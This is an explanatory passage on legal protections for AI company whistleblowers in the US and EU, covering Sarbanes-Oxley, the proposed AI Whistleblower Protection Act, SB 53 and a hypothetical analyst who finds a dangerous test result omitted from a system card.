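Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It protects whistleblowers at companies with publicly traded shares and at subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. Anthropic's staff came under the act when the company listed its shares in November 2026, and xAI's staff did when its parent, SpaceX, listed. Google's staff were already covered through its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026, so the act still did not cover most of its employees.

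A stock market listing does not give a company's staff a general right to report dangerous models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act covers reports of fraud and of violations of securities rules. An Anthropic researcher who warned that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not be protected for that warning alone. She might be protected if she reasonably believed that the company had told investors the risk was low while holding test results that showed otherwise. Investors have reason to care about that risk because a catastrophe could cost them their whole investment.

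An AI safety employee could report concerns to a federal agency, to Congress or to her manager, but the press is not among the protected recipients. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper.

The act may also help some outside assessors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it covers employees of a listed company's contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes this ruling in its argument for protecting AI evaluators. A firm that Anthropic pays to test its models might count as a contractor, but an unpaid assessor such as METR would have a weaker claim.

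The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and possible rewards, but only to people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under a commission rule, neither public nor private companies may stop people from contacting it about possible securities violations. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the commission to examine whether the company's staff agreements broke that rule.

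### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

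The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager. If the company retaliated, she could file a complaint with the Labor Department, and if the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

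Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show reasonable grounds for believing both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and also protect reports of violations of state AI laws, which the bill leaves out.

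The bill also does not specify whether employees can recover lost shares. Suppose an analyst earns $300,000 a year. Her company dismisses her and takes back $2 million of her shares, and she is out of work for a year. She would lose $2.3 million, and double back pay would give her $600,000. If she has an even chance of winning, the bill would reduce her expected loss to $2 million, or to $1 million if a court could also restore her shares. With the earlier figures of a 10% chance of punishment and a 5% chance of changing the decision, she would speak up only if the change was worth more than $4 million to her, or more than $2 million if the shares could be restored. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill could settle the question.

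The Senate referred the bill to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December, no evidence had emerged that either version had become law.

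The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the freeze applied to SB 53's transparency rules, a misleading system card might no longer violate state law, and employees would lose some of their protection for reporting it.

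In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies regulated by the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The commission polices deceptive business practices across most of the economy, so the bill could help staff who think a company has misled its customers about safety.

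The federal regulator that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would create could also give staff somewhere to take technical warnings where people might understand them.

### Europe since August 2026

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people than any of these American laws. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to Koivula and Koch. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. On the same day the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, gained formal powers to investigate their developers and enforce the rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

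The directive protects reports of broken rules, so it appears to have the same gap as most American law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it on that basis.

People can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. They can also go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had other good grounds for its actions. Her burden is lighter than under the American test because she does not have to show that the report contributed to the harm.

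The AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool that lets people stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen whether the case is within its powers, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, reports on what it has done. Before August, people who used the tool had confidentiality but no automatic legal protection under the directive.

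An American employee could use the tool too. But European law would probably not stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing her under a California contract, so her main protection would be anonymity.

### One missing test result

Suppose a risk analyst works in California for a large, publicly traded AI developer. Her tests show that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a deadly pathogen. The system card leaves out this result and rates the biological risk as low.

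SB 53 requires only summaries of test results, and any summary leaves things out. A company may also redact information to protect public safety, but it must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This company did not disclose any redaction. The analyst therefore has a good argument that the card is misleading, but her protection depends on whom she tells:

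| Whom she tells | California law | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU directive, if she worked there | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes the omission defrauds investors | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to the danger |
| The state attorney general | Yes | No, only federal bodies | Yes, for the national authority or the AI Office | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
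| An outside assessor | No | No | Only if the company uses the assessor as its reporting channel | No |
| A journalist | No | No | Only if the conditions for going public apply | No |

If the system card had left out a smaller danger, such as a flaw that might injure a dozen people, SB 53 would probably not protect staff who reported it. LawAI notes that New York law can protect staff who report significant harm to even one person.

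None of these American laws clearly protects an analyst who takes the result to an outside assessor, who may understand it better than anyone else on the list. That includes outside contacts like those of Korbak and Balesni at OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to assessors who have access to a company's systems under a written agreement. That would protect an assessor who reports to the authorities, but not an employee who talks to the assessor. Government evaluators of the kind the SAFE AI Act proposes would probably count as a federal authority under SB 53, so covered employees in California could report dangers to them with legal protection.

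Telling several people can also weaken her case. If she tells her manager and then gives the result to METR, the company can argue that it would have dismissed anyone who passed confidential results to an outsider. She would do better to see a lawyer first. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of the law.

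### Weak reports, leaked secrets and costs

A law that protects anyone with a reasonable fear will also protect people who turn out to be wrong. Employers worry that they will have to investigate many weak reports. If a company received 50 a year and each took 40 hours to check, the work would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. A company that builds models it considers potentially catastrophic can afford that position. Requiring employees to be right would do more harm, because it would silence people who had noticed something worrying but could not yet prove it.

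Some employees may also make a report because they expect to be dismissed and want protection. UBS and business groups argued in Murray's case that employers would be liable for legitimate decisions unless staff had to prove a retaliatory motive. The Supreme Court replied that employers can defend themselves by proving they would have made the same decision without the report, and that Congress had deliberately given employers less protection than they have under some other laws. A company should be able to prove this if it has written records of poor work from before the report, and will find it harder without them.

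None of the American laws explicitly protects telling the press, so Achiam's fear that whistleblower rights would let staff publish secrets at will does not fit them. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and state officials must consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. The objection has more force against the European rules, which protect going public, but only in limited circumstances. Hackers could target a government office that collects descriptions of dangerous models, so such an office should have strong security.

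Lawsuits can be expensive even for an employer with a good defence. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Murray's award came with $1.77 million in legal fees, which UBS no longer had to pay after the appeal. A leading AI company could easily afford such sums, but the federal bill would apply to almost any employer and defines AI very broadly. A small firm that builds scheduling software could face the same procedures as OpenAI. Congress could reduce this burden by limiting the bill to companies that develop or test the most capable models.

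Employers' most serious worry is that a court might order a company to return a suspected leaker to a job with access to secrets. But SB 53 lets a company discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim, even while a court order protects her. A judge could also order the company to keep paying her until the case ends, without restoring her access.

### What a lawsuit can't restore

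UBS dismissed Murray in early 2012, and thirteen years later an appeals court ordered another trial. Few AI safety staff could wait that long, and the models they had warned about would be obsolete by then. Under the federal bill, an employee might have to wait 180 days before going to court, and even that could be longer than the time between a failed test and a release. OpenAI released Astra within a month of disclosing its worrying cyber results.

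People who work in the United States on a temporary H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid retaliation through a person's immigration status. This would stop a manager from threatening such retaliation, but the 60-day limit would still apply after an ordinary dismissal.

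Retaliation that doesn't reduce an employee's pay is harder to prove and to compensate. A research lead might stop inviting an analyst to planning meetings, give her next test to someone else or cut her team's computing budget. Each decision could have an innocent explanation, and if she has lost no pay, she would receive nothing from an award of double back pay. A judge can order a company to restore an employee's title but can hardly make colleagues tell her informally about problems they notice.

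A report may also change nothing, even if the law protects the person who makes it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes an AIWI survey of staff at leading AI companies in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The unanimous answer suggests a small or unusually distrustful sample, but it is still a poor sign for laws that depend on staff going to the authorities.

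The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring would have had no grounds to sue, because nobody is known to have punished them.
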